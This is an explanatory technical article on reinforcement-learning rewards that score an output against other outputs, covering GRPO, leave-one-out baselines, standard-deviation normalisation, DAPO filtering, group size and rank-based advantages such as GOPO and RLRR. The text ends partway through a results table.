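# Rewards that score an output against a reference set of other outputs

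## How a reward can depend on other outputs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces an output (a chess move, a walking gait, an answer to a maths question), a scoring procedure assigns the output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the output itself, as when an answer is marked right or wrong. Many current methods instead score an output by comparing it with other outputs, so the same answer can receive a high reward at one point in training and zero at another.

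An *absolute reward*, r(y), depends only on the prompt and the output y. An example is a reward for a correct final answer. A *relative reward*, r(y; R), also depends on a *reference set* R, the other outputs with which the scoring procedure compares y. For instance, an output might earn a reward if it is better than half of the other attempts. Changing R can therefore change the relative reward even if y stays the same.

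The comparison can enter when an output is scored or afterwards, when the algorithm adjusts the score, so the vocabulary is somewhat ambiguous. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) use "absolute" for any score that a checker gives an output in isolation, even if the algorithm then subtracts a group average. The notation r(y; R) covers that case too, because learning depends on the final number used in the update.

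### From a score to an update

The system being trained is a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs. A language model is a policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), samples one, appends it and repeats. The product of the sampled tokens' probabilities is π(y | x), the probability of the whole response y. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average over all the responses the policy might give. There are too many to list, so trainers sample. They often sample several responses to the same prompt. These responses form a *group*, and a response's *siblings* are the other members of its group.

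The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that expected reward rises fastest:

policy gradient = average over sampled y of [ r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The second factor is the direction that makes y more likely. Training therefore consists of sampling some responses, scoring them, raising each one's probability in proportion to its score, and repeating with the new policy. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, derives the formula from the rule that the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. This rule turns the derivative of an average, which is hard to compute, into an average that can be estimated from samples.

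Taken literally, the recipe is very noisy. Suppose a policy has only two outputs, A with score 101 and B with score 100, and picks each half the time. One parameter controls the choice, and larger values favour A. A sampled A pushes the parameter up by 50.5, and a sampled B pushes it down by 50. The average push is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but it takes many samples to detect because the individual pushes are so much larger. Subtracting 100.5 from both scores removes this noise without changing the average. A sampled A then pushes the parameter up by 0.25, and so does a sampled B, because its adjusted score of −0.5 reverses the direction of its push.

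The subtracted number is a *baseline*, and it does not change the average gradient. Probabilities sum to 1, so making some outputs likelier makes others less likely, and the directions ∇ log π(y | x) cancel when averaged over the policy's own samples. Multiplying them by a baseline still gives an average of zero. This requires only that the baseline not depend on the output whose score it adjusts. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that the baseline may depend on all the other samples in the group.

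The *advantage* is an output's score minus the baseline, and it multiplies the output's update. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the baseline is the expected reward, an output that scores exactly as expected has an advantage of zero and contributes nothing to the update.

An older way to get the baseline is to train a second network, a critic, to predict the expected reward. For language models, this takes a lot of memory because the critic is comparable in size to the policy, according to *CRAFT* (2026). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, drops the critic and uses the group's average score as the baseline. It then divides the difference between each score and the baseline by the group's standard deviation. *CRAFT* describes GRPO as the de facto choice for training models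 to reason. At least part of its appeal is that dropping the critic saves memory.

### One output in two groups

Five responses to one prompt might score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 0. If each response's reward is its score minus the group's mean, which is 6, the response that scored 6 gets a reward of 0 and contributes nothing to the update. If the other four responses had scored 10, 9, 8 and 7, the mean would be 8, and the same response would get a reward of −2, so the update would make it less likely.

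The first group's mean is low mainly because one output failed. Without that output, the mean of the remaining four would be 7.5, and the output that scored 6 would earn −1.5.

Niu and colleagues are particularly concerned about the second group, where a valid solution can get a negative advantage because the other responses are strong. They propose a minimum advantage for any correct response. Whether −2 is a mistake depends on what the scores measure. If the gap between 6 and 10 is a real difference in quality, a policy that averages 8 should produce fewer 6s. But the −2 trains the policy to avoid a right answer if both responses are correct and the gap only reflects the reward model's preference for a writing style.

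The group mean strictly violates the condition on baselines because it includes the output's own score, but this matters very little. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, compare it with the *leave-one-out* baseline, the mean of the siblings only. In the second group the siblings average 8.5, so the output that scored 6 gets −2.5 with the leave-one-out baseline and four-fifths of that, −2, with the group mean. For a group of G outputs the factor is (G−1)/G for every member, so it can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

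They also identify a case in which subtracting a baseline changes the expected update. In practice, the responses often come from a slightly older copy of the model, or from a copy running on different software. Trainers correct for the mismatch by weighting each response by a ratio of probabilities, which they usually cap to keep it from growing too large. With the cap, the weighted directions no longer cancel to zero, so a constant added to every reward no longer drops out.

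### Three choices

Anyone designing a relative reward has to decide which outputs to include in R, how to compare the output with R, and how to turn the comparison into a number. These decisions are largely independent.

Members of R come from three main sources. Language model training usually uses siblings, because the trainer has already generated them. When the aim is exploration, the set usually consists of past outputs. In novelty search, an evolutionary method, it is normally the current population plus an archive of earlier individuals (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021, *BR-NS*). The third source is a collection that stays fixed throughout training, such as recordings of an expert.

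The comparison can use scores or content. GRPO compares scores, so a checker or reward model must first grade every response. Novelty search compares content. It describes each individual's behaviour as a point in space (for example, where a robot ended up in a maze) and takes the average distance to the k nearest points in R. This distance doesn't measure success, so an individual can score highly by failing in a way that no other has. Agreement rewards also compare content, but a response scores higher when its siblings reach the same answer.

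Turning the comparison into a number looks like a detail, but it isn't. *Which* average to subtract is already a decision, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists the group mean, the leave-one-out mean, the median and a learned critic as alternatives. Ranks need a conversion rule too. One of the rules in Niu and colleagues spaces the ranks evenly from 1 for the best output to 0 for the worst. The response with score 6 then fares as follows:

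| Rule | Among 9, 8, 7, 6, 0 | Among 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus group mean | 0 | −2 |
| Score minus leave-one-out mean | 0 | −2.5 |
| Score minus group median | −1 | −2 |
| Evenly spaced rank, 1 to 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The median row differs from the mean row in the first group because the worst sibling's score has little effect on the median. The rank row would be the same whether the failed response scored 5 or −1000.

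### Less noise, or a different goal

Some of these rules only make learning steadier, while others change what the policy learns to do. The condition on baselines determines which. If a relative reward equals an absolute reward minus something that does not depend on the output, the policy is still maximising the absolute reward. In the two groups above, subtracting the mean leaves a 9 exactly 2 points ahead of a 7 in the same group, whatever the mean is. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) find that a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean has the same reward term as ordinary training on a reward model, and that dividing by the standard deviation changes that term.

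Some rules can favour a policy with a lower expected score. Suppose a safe kind of response always scores 6, while a risky kind scores 7 two times in three and 0 otherwise, for an average of about 4.7. A policy that maximises expected score should choose the safe kind. But if the better response in each pair gets a reward of +1 and the worse gets −1, the policy learns to choose the risky kind, because it beats the safe kind two times in three. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO reduces to this rule when groups contain only two responses.

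Comparisons of content usually change the goal as well, and often that is the whole reason for using them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when only correctness is rewarded, any policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs attains the maximum, whether it repeats one solution or spreads its probability over a hundred. Accidents of training therefore determine which of these policies results. Adding a bonus for outputs that differ from the others sampled alongside them gives the more varied policy a higher reward.

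Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove a stronger result, that no fixed reward on states and actions can express certain goals. Their example is pure exploration, where the aim is to spread visits as evenly as possible. Under any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal. If an agent can choose between two rooms and one gives more reward, staying there is best. If both give the same reward, an even split is optimal, but so is never leaving the first room. No fixed reward makes the even split the only optimal choice, but rewarding the agent for entering whichever room it has visited less keeps it moving between the two.

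Changing the goal has a drawback when the original goal still matters. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a method that multiplies the task reward by a diversity term. This preserves diversity and improves performance, but the diversity term distorts the ranking of policies below the best one, so a policy that is worse at the task can score higher than a better one.

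The leave-one-out baseline is safe when each sibling's score depends only on that sibling. If the raw reward is already relative, such as the distance to the nearest sibling, then the siblings' rewards depend on y. Their average does too, and subtracting it can bias the update. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) addresses such a case, where the objective is the best score among K samples, and replaces the leave-one-out baseline with a "leave-two-out" baseline.

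### Why the reward moves during training

The groups 9, 8, 7, 6, 0 and 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 could be samples from the same model, taken a thousand updates apart. When R comes from the policy, every improvement in the policy raises the standard the next output has to meet. A reward that changes in this way is *nonstationary*.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) describes an extreme case, in which a point's score depends on its quantile, the share of the current policy's own samples that do better. The average score over the policy's samples stays constant however good the policy becomes, because half of the samples are always in the better half. If the reference set shifted while the algorithm computed the update, the gradient would vanish, because right after a move, "previously good points do not seem so good any more." The algorithms therefore hold the reference distribution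 fixed, compute the step against it, and refresh it afterwards. GRPO similarly treats a group's advantages as fixed numbers during an update.

A plot of relative rewards may therefore not show progress. The mean-subtracted rewards in both example groups sum to zero, although the second group scores 2 points higher on average. Tracking progress requires logging the absolute scores separately.

The signal also disappears when a right-or-wrong checker marks every response in a group correct, because there are no differences left to learn from. Niu and colleagues found that the share of prompts whose groups had both correct and incorrect responses fell below 40% in the later stages of training.

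When only the baseline changes, the advantages drift but the goal stays the same. With rewards for novelty or diversity, the goal itself changes. Salehi and colleagues index novelty by generation because a behaviour that was rare in generation 5 may be common by generation 100. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which looks for varied policies that all perform a task nearly optimally, builds on the same mathematics as the two-room example, and its reward at each round depends on where the earlier policies have been, on average. Learning converges less easily under such a reward than under a fixed one, and some methods shrink the bonus as the agent learns.

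If a rule compares one output at a time with a frozen collection R, r(y; R) is an ordinary fixed function of y. But if the rule compares the policy's behaviour as a whole with R, the reward can still change as the policy changes. In one case that Zahavy and colleagues treat, an agent learns to visit each state as often as a fixed expert did. The reward for a state is positive while the agent visits it less often than the expert did, zero when the frequencies match, and negative if the agent visits it more often. The expert's frequencies stay fixed, but the reward changes because it also depends on the agent's own.

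## Scoring an output against the average of its group

GRPO is the standard way to score an output against its group's average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a model with 7 billion parameters on maths questions. One update has five steps:

1. Sample G outputs for a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each output, which gives rewards R₁ to R_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward μ from each.
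4. Divide each result by the group's standard deviation σ. This gives the advantage, A = (R − μ)/σ.
5. Apply an output's advantage to every one of its tokens and update the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and scored them with a reward model. Later work on reasoning mostly uses a checker that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither of these changes the advantage.

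With right-or-wrong rewards, everything depends on k, the number of correct outputs. The mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G. For a group of eight:

| Correct outputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The weights in a group always sum to zero, so in a group of eight, a lone success or a lone failure gets seven times the weight of each other output. Scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 doesn't change the weights, because the subtraction and division remove any shift or change of scale.

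The large advantages in the first and last rows might suggest that lopsided groups produce the largest updates, but they don't. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, add up a group's weighted directions and get

update = σ × (average direction of correct outputs − average direction of wrong outputs)

where an output's direction is ∇ log π(y | x), the change in parameters that makes it likelier. For a given contrast between right and wrong outputs, the update is therefore largest when the group splits evenly, with σ = 0.5, and about a third smaller when one output in eight is correct.

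### The group mean as a leave-one-out baseline

*Back to Basics* (2024) applies the leave-one-out baseline to language models under the name RLOO and credits the method to Kool and colleagues (2019). The factor of (G−1)/G that separates it from the group mean takes two lines to derive. Let b be the mean score of an output's G − 1 siblings. The group's total score is then R + (G−1)b, so

μ = (R + (G−1)b) / G

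R − μ = ((G−1)/G) × (R − b)

The second line follows from the first by subtraction. Subtracting the group mean shrinks every advantage by the same factor, so the average update has exactly the right direction but is slightly too small. In the group with one success, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 and −1/7. Multiplying them by 7/8 gives 0.875 and −0.125, the same values as subtracting the group mean from the scores.

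The learning rate can absorb the factor only while G stays fixed, because the factor rises with G, from 1/2 at G = 2 to 63/64 at G = 64.

### Why the comparison stays within one prompt

A trainer could instead subtract the average of the whole batch, which would also be a legitimate baseline if it left out the output being scored, but the results would be noisier. Suppose a batch contains one prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time and another that it solves 10% of the time. The batch average is about 0.5, so nearly every output on the easy prompt gets +0.5 and nearly every output on the hard one gets −0.5. These scores mostly reflect which prompt the output answered. With a separate average for each prompt, a typical success on the easy prompt gets +0.1 and a typical failure on the hard one gets −0.1. The average squared advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

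In *Write, Execute, Refine*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write instructions for a second, frozen model that carries out tasks with software tools. They compare instructions only within groups written from the same starting point, because success varies far more between tasks than between different instructions for the same task. An absolute reward would therefore mostly measure how hard the task was.

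Subtracting the prompt's average adjusts for differences in difficulty between prompts, but dividing by the standard deviation then gives each prompt a weight that depends on its difficulty.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

For right-or-wrong rewards, let p be the policy's probability of answering a given prompt correctly. Subtracting the mean gives an average update of ∇p, apart from the constant factor, so training raises the success rate. In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1−p)). Dividing by it gives

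∇p / √(p(1−p))

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. The derivative of arcsin u is 1/√(1−u²), and the derivative of √p is 1/(2√p), so the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 2 × 1/√(1−p) × 1/(2√p), or 1/√(p(1−p)). Multiplying by ∇p gives the expression above. GRPO with large groups therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, whereas subtracting only the mean would maximise the average of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, October 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, October 2025) both derive this result.

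With only one prompt the change is harmless, because 2 arcsin √p rises whenever p does. With several prompts, it can reverse which of two policies is better:

| Success on two prompts | Average success rate | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 1.11 |
| 2% and 60% | 31% | 1.03 |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 2.03 |
| 98% and 40% | 69% | 2.11 |

In the first pair, the arcsine objective gives a higher score to the policy that keeps some ability on the hard prompt, even though that policy has a lower success rate. That may be what a trainer wants. In the second pair, the objective rewards perfecting a nearly solved prompt at the expense of a half-solved one, which is harder to defend. The objective weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at both 0.05 and 0.95.

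This extra weight is relative to the success-rate objective. Suk and Duan (2026) show in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* that the gradient of that objective is p(1−p) times the contrast between correct and wrong outputs. It therefore shrinks as a prompt's success rate p approaches 0% or 100%. Dividing by the standard deviation replaces p(1−p) with its square root, which shrinks more slowly. At p = 0.99 the two factors are about 0.01 and 0.1. Suk and Duan analyse the division as a change in step size. They prove that overly large steps can make performance collapse, and that with a fixed learning rate the success rate can stall below 100%.

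Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to the plain success rate, and point out that if a model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, the same solution maximizes both objectives. For such a model, the choice of objective affects only the path training takes. But a model that can't solve every prompt has to make trade-offs like those in the table.

Bay and Yearick estimate the size of the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems for which another model's success rate over 64 attempts is known. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The share of the gradient from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

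These figures assume very large groups, and the distortion is much milder in small ones. With two or three outputs per group, every group that contains both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so GRPO divides by a constant and maximises the plain success rate. At G = 8, a small improvement on a prompt with a 5% success rate gets about 1.3 times the weight of the same improvement at 50%, compared with 2.3 times in the large-group limit. In a simulation at G = 8, Bay and Yearick found that the share of the gradient that went to extreme prompts rose from 14.3% to 17.0%. Implementations also add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves the objective back towards p.

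### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies the weighting of extreme prompts as a bias and proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by σ. The resulting advantage equals the leave-one-out advantage up to the constant factor.

Dr. GRPO also drops a second division, by output length, and divides by a constant instead. GRPO averages the update over each output's tokens, so each token of a long output gets a smaller share of the advantage. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.38, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one gets. This favours long answers among wrong ones and short answers among correct ones. The paper reports the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula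 does not contain it.

In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, GRPO's outputs kept getting longer after the reward had largely stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter, and reasoning accuracy stayed about the same. The change in length is what one would expect from removing the length division. Because the experiment removed both divisions together, it provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by σ alone.

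Bay and Yearick isolate the effect of σ in their simulation, which trains 6,000 artificial prompts with starting difficulties drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may be due to speed, since σ is never above 0.5 and GRPO's updates are therefore at least twice as large at the same learning rate. Each artificial prompt also has its own parameter, so improving one never makes another worse, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

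*DAPO* (2025), a system from ByteDance and several universities, keeps the division by σ. Its main change to the group comparison is to discard every group in which all the outputs are correct or all are wrong, and to keep sampling until the batch is full. It also weights all tokens in a group equally, so longer outputs have more influence. Other changes allow larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and soften the penalty for outputs that exceed the length limit.

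With a 32-billion-parameter model and 16 outputs per prompt, plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. Adding all of DAPO's changes, one after another, raised the score to 50%. The filter, added last, gave the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, though its effect might differ if it were added first.

### Groups that give no update

The filter removes groups whose outputs all have the same score, because every advantage in such a group is zero. If all eight outputs in a group fail, the group gives no update because it contains no successful output to make more likely, even though the policy needs to improve on that prompt.

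If the outputs are independent and each is correct with probability p, all G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1−p)^G. The probability of an uninformative group is therefore

p^G + (1−p)^G

At G = 8, the probability that all outputs in a group are correct or all are incorrect is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 10% of the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. It is also 43% for a prompt solved 90% of the time and 66% for one solved 95% of the time.

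Bay and Yearick average the formula over the success rates in Big-Math:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gives almost the same figure, 43%. The 44% comes from one fixed model, Llama-3.1-8B, on one collection of problems, so GRPO could give a different figure with other models or problems. The share usually changes during training as the policy learns to answer more prompts correctly. In *DAPO*'s training run, the share of prompts with only correct outputs kept rising.

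Larger groups help only up to a point. About 11% of the problems had either no successes or no failures in 64 attempts, and Bay and Yearick treat these as uninformative at any group size, which is probably too pessimistic. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so some of these problems would eventually produce a group with both successes and failures.

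Uninformative groups waste the sampling that produced them. They also add zeros to the batch's average update, which shrinks it, and leave fewer prompts to average out the noise. Filtering them out fixes the last two problems but requires more samples. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, a rule that resampled uninformative groups learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. *DAPO* reports that the extra sampling need not slow training, because the longest outputs usually determine how long a batch takes.

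### Bias after filtering

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that once uninformative groups are excluded, the group mean is a biased estimate of the policy's success rate. On average, it is too high for prompts with a success rate below 0.5 and too low for prompts with a rate above 0.5, so advantages are too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones.

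To see the cause in an extreme case, suppose p is 5% and G is 8. Any group that survives the filter has at least one correct output, so its mean is at least 12.5%, which is above the true success rate. The average mean across surviving groups is 14.9%. Yang and colleagues show that every surviving group's mean is too high whenever p is below 1/G. For groups of two to eight outputs, with hard prompts spread evenly between p = 0 and p = 0.5, the advantage is too low more than 63% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

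This seems to contradict the proof that subtracting the mean is unbiased, but the two results average over different groups. Take one wrong output on the 5% prompt and use the leave-one-out baseline. Its true advantage is 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. There are two cases:

- With probability 0.698, all seven siblings are wrong too. The advantage is 0, and the filter discards the group.
- With probability 0.302, at least one sibling is correct. The advantage then averages −0.166.

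The overall average is 0.302 × (−0.166) = −0.05, the true value. Averaging only the surviving groups leaves out the zeros that balance the larger penalties. Yang and colleagues state that their result applies only after this selection, and that the advantage is unbiased without it.

Filtering doesn't necessarily change the average direction of the update either, because the discarded groups would have added zero to it. If the trainer replaces them with groups for freshly drawn prompts, every prompt's expected contribution grows by the same factor. But if the trainer keeps resampling the *same* prompt until it gets a mixed group, the objective does change. Each prompt's contribution is then multiplied by 1/(1 − p^G − (1−p)^G), which is about 3 for the 5% prompt and about 1 for a prompt at 50%.

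In the 5% example, filtering mainly distorts the advantages of wrong answers, whose average penalty in surviving groups is almost three times the true value. Yang and colleagues emphasise instead that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. A correct answer in a surviving group does have an average advantage of 0.83, against a true value of 0.95. But 0.83 is almost exactly 7/8 of 0.95, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the constant factor (G−1)/G, which affects every output.

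Their correction, HA-DW, tracks the policy's recent success rate across batches. On prompts harder than this running average, it increases the weight of correct answers and reduces the weight of wrong ones. On easier prompts it does the reverse. Adding it to GRPO raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On the hardest problems in one benchmark, the smaller model gained 3.4 percentage points.

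These gains don't show that the bias was what limited GRPO. HA-DW changes how much the policy learns from rare successes and rare failures, which could help even if the original average update had no bias. A version that used a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of the running average reached 47.8%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement.

### How group size matters

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per prompt, *DAPO* used 16, and other work commonly uses 8. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related methods because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs for the same prompt.

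A larger group is more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, the chance rises from 34% at G = 8 to 96% at G = 64. The group mean also becomes a more accurate baseline. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO becomes asymptotically equivalent to an ideal algorithm that knows the policy's true expected reward. When the trainer divides by σ, larger groups also move the objective from p towards the arcsine, so changing G can change what the policy learns as well as how noisy the learning is.

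The cost is fewer prompts. If a trainer can afford N outputs per update, groups of size G leave room for only N/G prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, work out the trade-off for the leave-one-out advantage without division by σ. The expected squared error of the estimated gradient is

c₁G/N + c₂/N + c₃/(N(G−1))

Here c₁ measures how much the ideal update differs from prompt to prompt, c₂ is the noise that would remain even with a perfect baseline, and c₃ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline with siblings. Raising G increases the first term, because the batch covers fewer prompts, and reduces the third. The total is smallest at

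G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

If c₃ is 49 times c₁, for example, the best group size is 8. This size does not depend on the budget N, so a trainer who can draw more samples should use them for more prompts and keep the groups the same size.

Gong and colleagues find that the best group size varies between datasets and during training, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe it as universal. Both c₁ and c₃ depend on the prompts and the current policy, so Gong and colleagues estimate the ratio from a small extra sample at the start, at step 25, and every 50 steps from step 50. On maths and coding tasks, models trained this way consistently outperformed models trained with fixed group sizes, with a modest increase in training time.

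The formula gives one group size for the whole batch, although prompts differ in how many outputs they need. Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for GRPO's average update to reach 95% of its large-group value. A prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 outputs, and one with a 5% success rate needs 69. At G = 8, the first gets 93% of its large-group update and the second gets 54%. A uniform group size therefore weakens GRPO's extra emphasis on the hardest prompts, which should receive the most.

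## Scoring an output by its rank

A trainer can sort the group by score and reward each output for its place in the order, rather than for how far its score is from the group's average. The size of the gaps between scores then has no effect. The idea comes from evolutionary optimisation, where researchers used it to cope with badly scaled scores.

### Fitness shaping in evolution strategies

An evolution strategy searches for a good set of numbers, such as the weights of a robot's controller. It keeps a probability distribution over candidates, draws a batch, measures each candidate's score (its *fitness*), and shifts the distribution towards the candidates that did well. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) presents a family of algorithms in which this shift is a form of policy gradient, with candidates in place of responses.

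*Fitness shaping* replaces the raw fitness in that gradient with a transformed value, usually one based on rank. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) explains that without this change, a few extreme values distort the gradient when fitness fluctuates wildly, and the search can settle too early or become numerically unstable.

Using ranks also means that changes to the scores don't affect the algorithm unless they change the scores' order. GRPO's advantage, a *z-score*, stays the same only when a trainer adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by a positive constant. If a trainer squares the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 0, the z-score of the fourth output falls from 0 to −0.36, but its rank stays the same.

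Wierstra and colleagues give the candidate with rank k in a batch of λ the value

u = max(0, log(λ/2 + 1) − log k) / S − 1/λ

where S is the sum of the max(0, …) terms over the batch, so the values add up to zero. This formula favours the best candidates and gives roughly the bottom half the same value. The exact shape seems to matter little. In Wierstra and colleagues' experience, other functions of rank work too, including one that rises linearly. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) lists z-scores as the alternative to ranks, and notes that both keep the size of updates under control.

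### GOPO: evenly spaced ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) apply linear ranks to language models in *GOPO*, short for Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. It is GRPO with a different advantage:

A = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

The best of G outputs gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. For a group of five:

| Score | z-score (GRPO) | GOPO | Evolution-strategy formula |
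|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |
| 0 | −1.90 | −2 | −0.20 |

With z-scores, the failed output carries half of the group's total weight. If it had scored −1000, the GOPO column would be the same, but the other four outputs would have had z-scores between 0.496 and 0.504, and the policy would have learned almost nothing about which of them was best.

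The argument for using ranks is that reward models learn from comparisons, usually between pairs of responses labeled with the one people preferred. The model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well. Niu and colleagues show that the standard loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so it doesn't bound the scores. Choi and colleagues conclude that the order of the scores is more reliable than their size.

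The gaps between scores still have meaning. Under the usual model of preferences, people will prefer each of two responses half the time if the gap is 0, and the higher-scoring one 88% of the time if the gap is 2. If those predictions were accurate, using ranks would discard useful information. The case for ranks therefore depends on the gaps being badly calibrated in practice.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction following, with eight outputs per prompt. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared outputs from the GOPO and GRPO models after equal numbers of training steps. At the end of training, GOPO won 54% of comparisons on average, with a range of 49% to 59% depending on the model, the task and how random the sampling was. Earlier in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate ranged from 52% to 61% on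 summaries and fell as low as 46% on chat. On instruction following, where a program checks the outputs, the smallest model reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO.

The improvement in speed was larger. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and GPT-5 rated the two models about equal at that point.

Part of this speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the noise in an update is proportional to the group's average squared advantage. For z-scores that average is always 1. For GOPO it is

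4(G+1) / (3(G−1))

The mean squared advantage in GOPO is 2 for a group of five, 1.71 for a group of eight, and close to 4/3 for a very large group. In GRPO it is 1. GOPO's is larger because its end points are at ±2. In a group of eight, end points of ±1.53 would bring it down to 1. With the end points at ±2, GOPO's typical advantage at that group size is about 31% larger than GRPO's, which acts like a higher learning rate unless the optimiser rescales the gradients. Choi and colleagues also found that GOPO's policy moved away from the starting model faster. Comparing the two methods at equal distances from that model, or giving GRPO a higher learning rate, would show how much of the gain comes from the ranks.

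Scoring by rank prevents extreme weights in large groups. A rank-based advantage cannot exceed 2, whereas a lone success among 64 outputs has a z-score of 7.9.

### RLRR: ranks that break ties

A right-or-wrong checker gives every correct output the same score, so it doesn't rank them. Niu and colleagues add that ranking in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), which has two forms.

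The *pure relative reward* is (G − rank)/(G − 1), the evenly spaced rule that runs from 1 to 0. GOPO's advantage is four times this reward minus 2. Applying GRPO's usual standardisation to the reward therefore gives GOPO with smaller end points. In the group of five, the advantages are 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41.

The *hybrid relative reward* keeps the checker's verdict and adds a small bonus:

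reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(G/rank − 1)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. In a group of eight, the bonus is 0.1 for the best output, 0.076 for the fourth and 0 for the last. A wrong answer can therefore never get a higher reward than a right one, but eight correct answers in a group now get different rewards, so the model can learn from them.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the bonus, so even a small one can do harm. If all eight answers are correct, the last-ranked one gets an advantage of −1.58, and the update makes that correct answer less likely. To prevent this, Niu and colleagues clip advantages to at least −0.001 for correct answers and at most 0.001 for wrong ones. In the all-correct group, the top four answers keep advantages between 0.47 and 1.12, and the other four have almost no effect.

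The order comes from a *ranking reward model*, a language model that reads four responses together and outputs their ranking. Its training examples place correct responses above incorrect ones. An ordinary reward model orders the responses within each class, but if it has scored an incorrect response above a correct one, a stronger language model orders them instead. During policy training, a group of eight responses is split into two lists of four, so the ranking model never directly compares responses in different lists. A final sort puts correct responses first and places shorter correct responses above longer ones, in bands of 2,048 tokens. The ranking model determines the order within a band.

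RLRR improved average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks and two sets of logic puzzles:

| Method | Maths, 1.5B model | Logic, 1.5B model | Maths, 8B model | Logic, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
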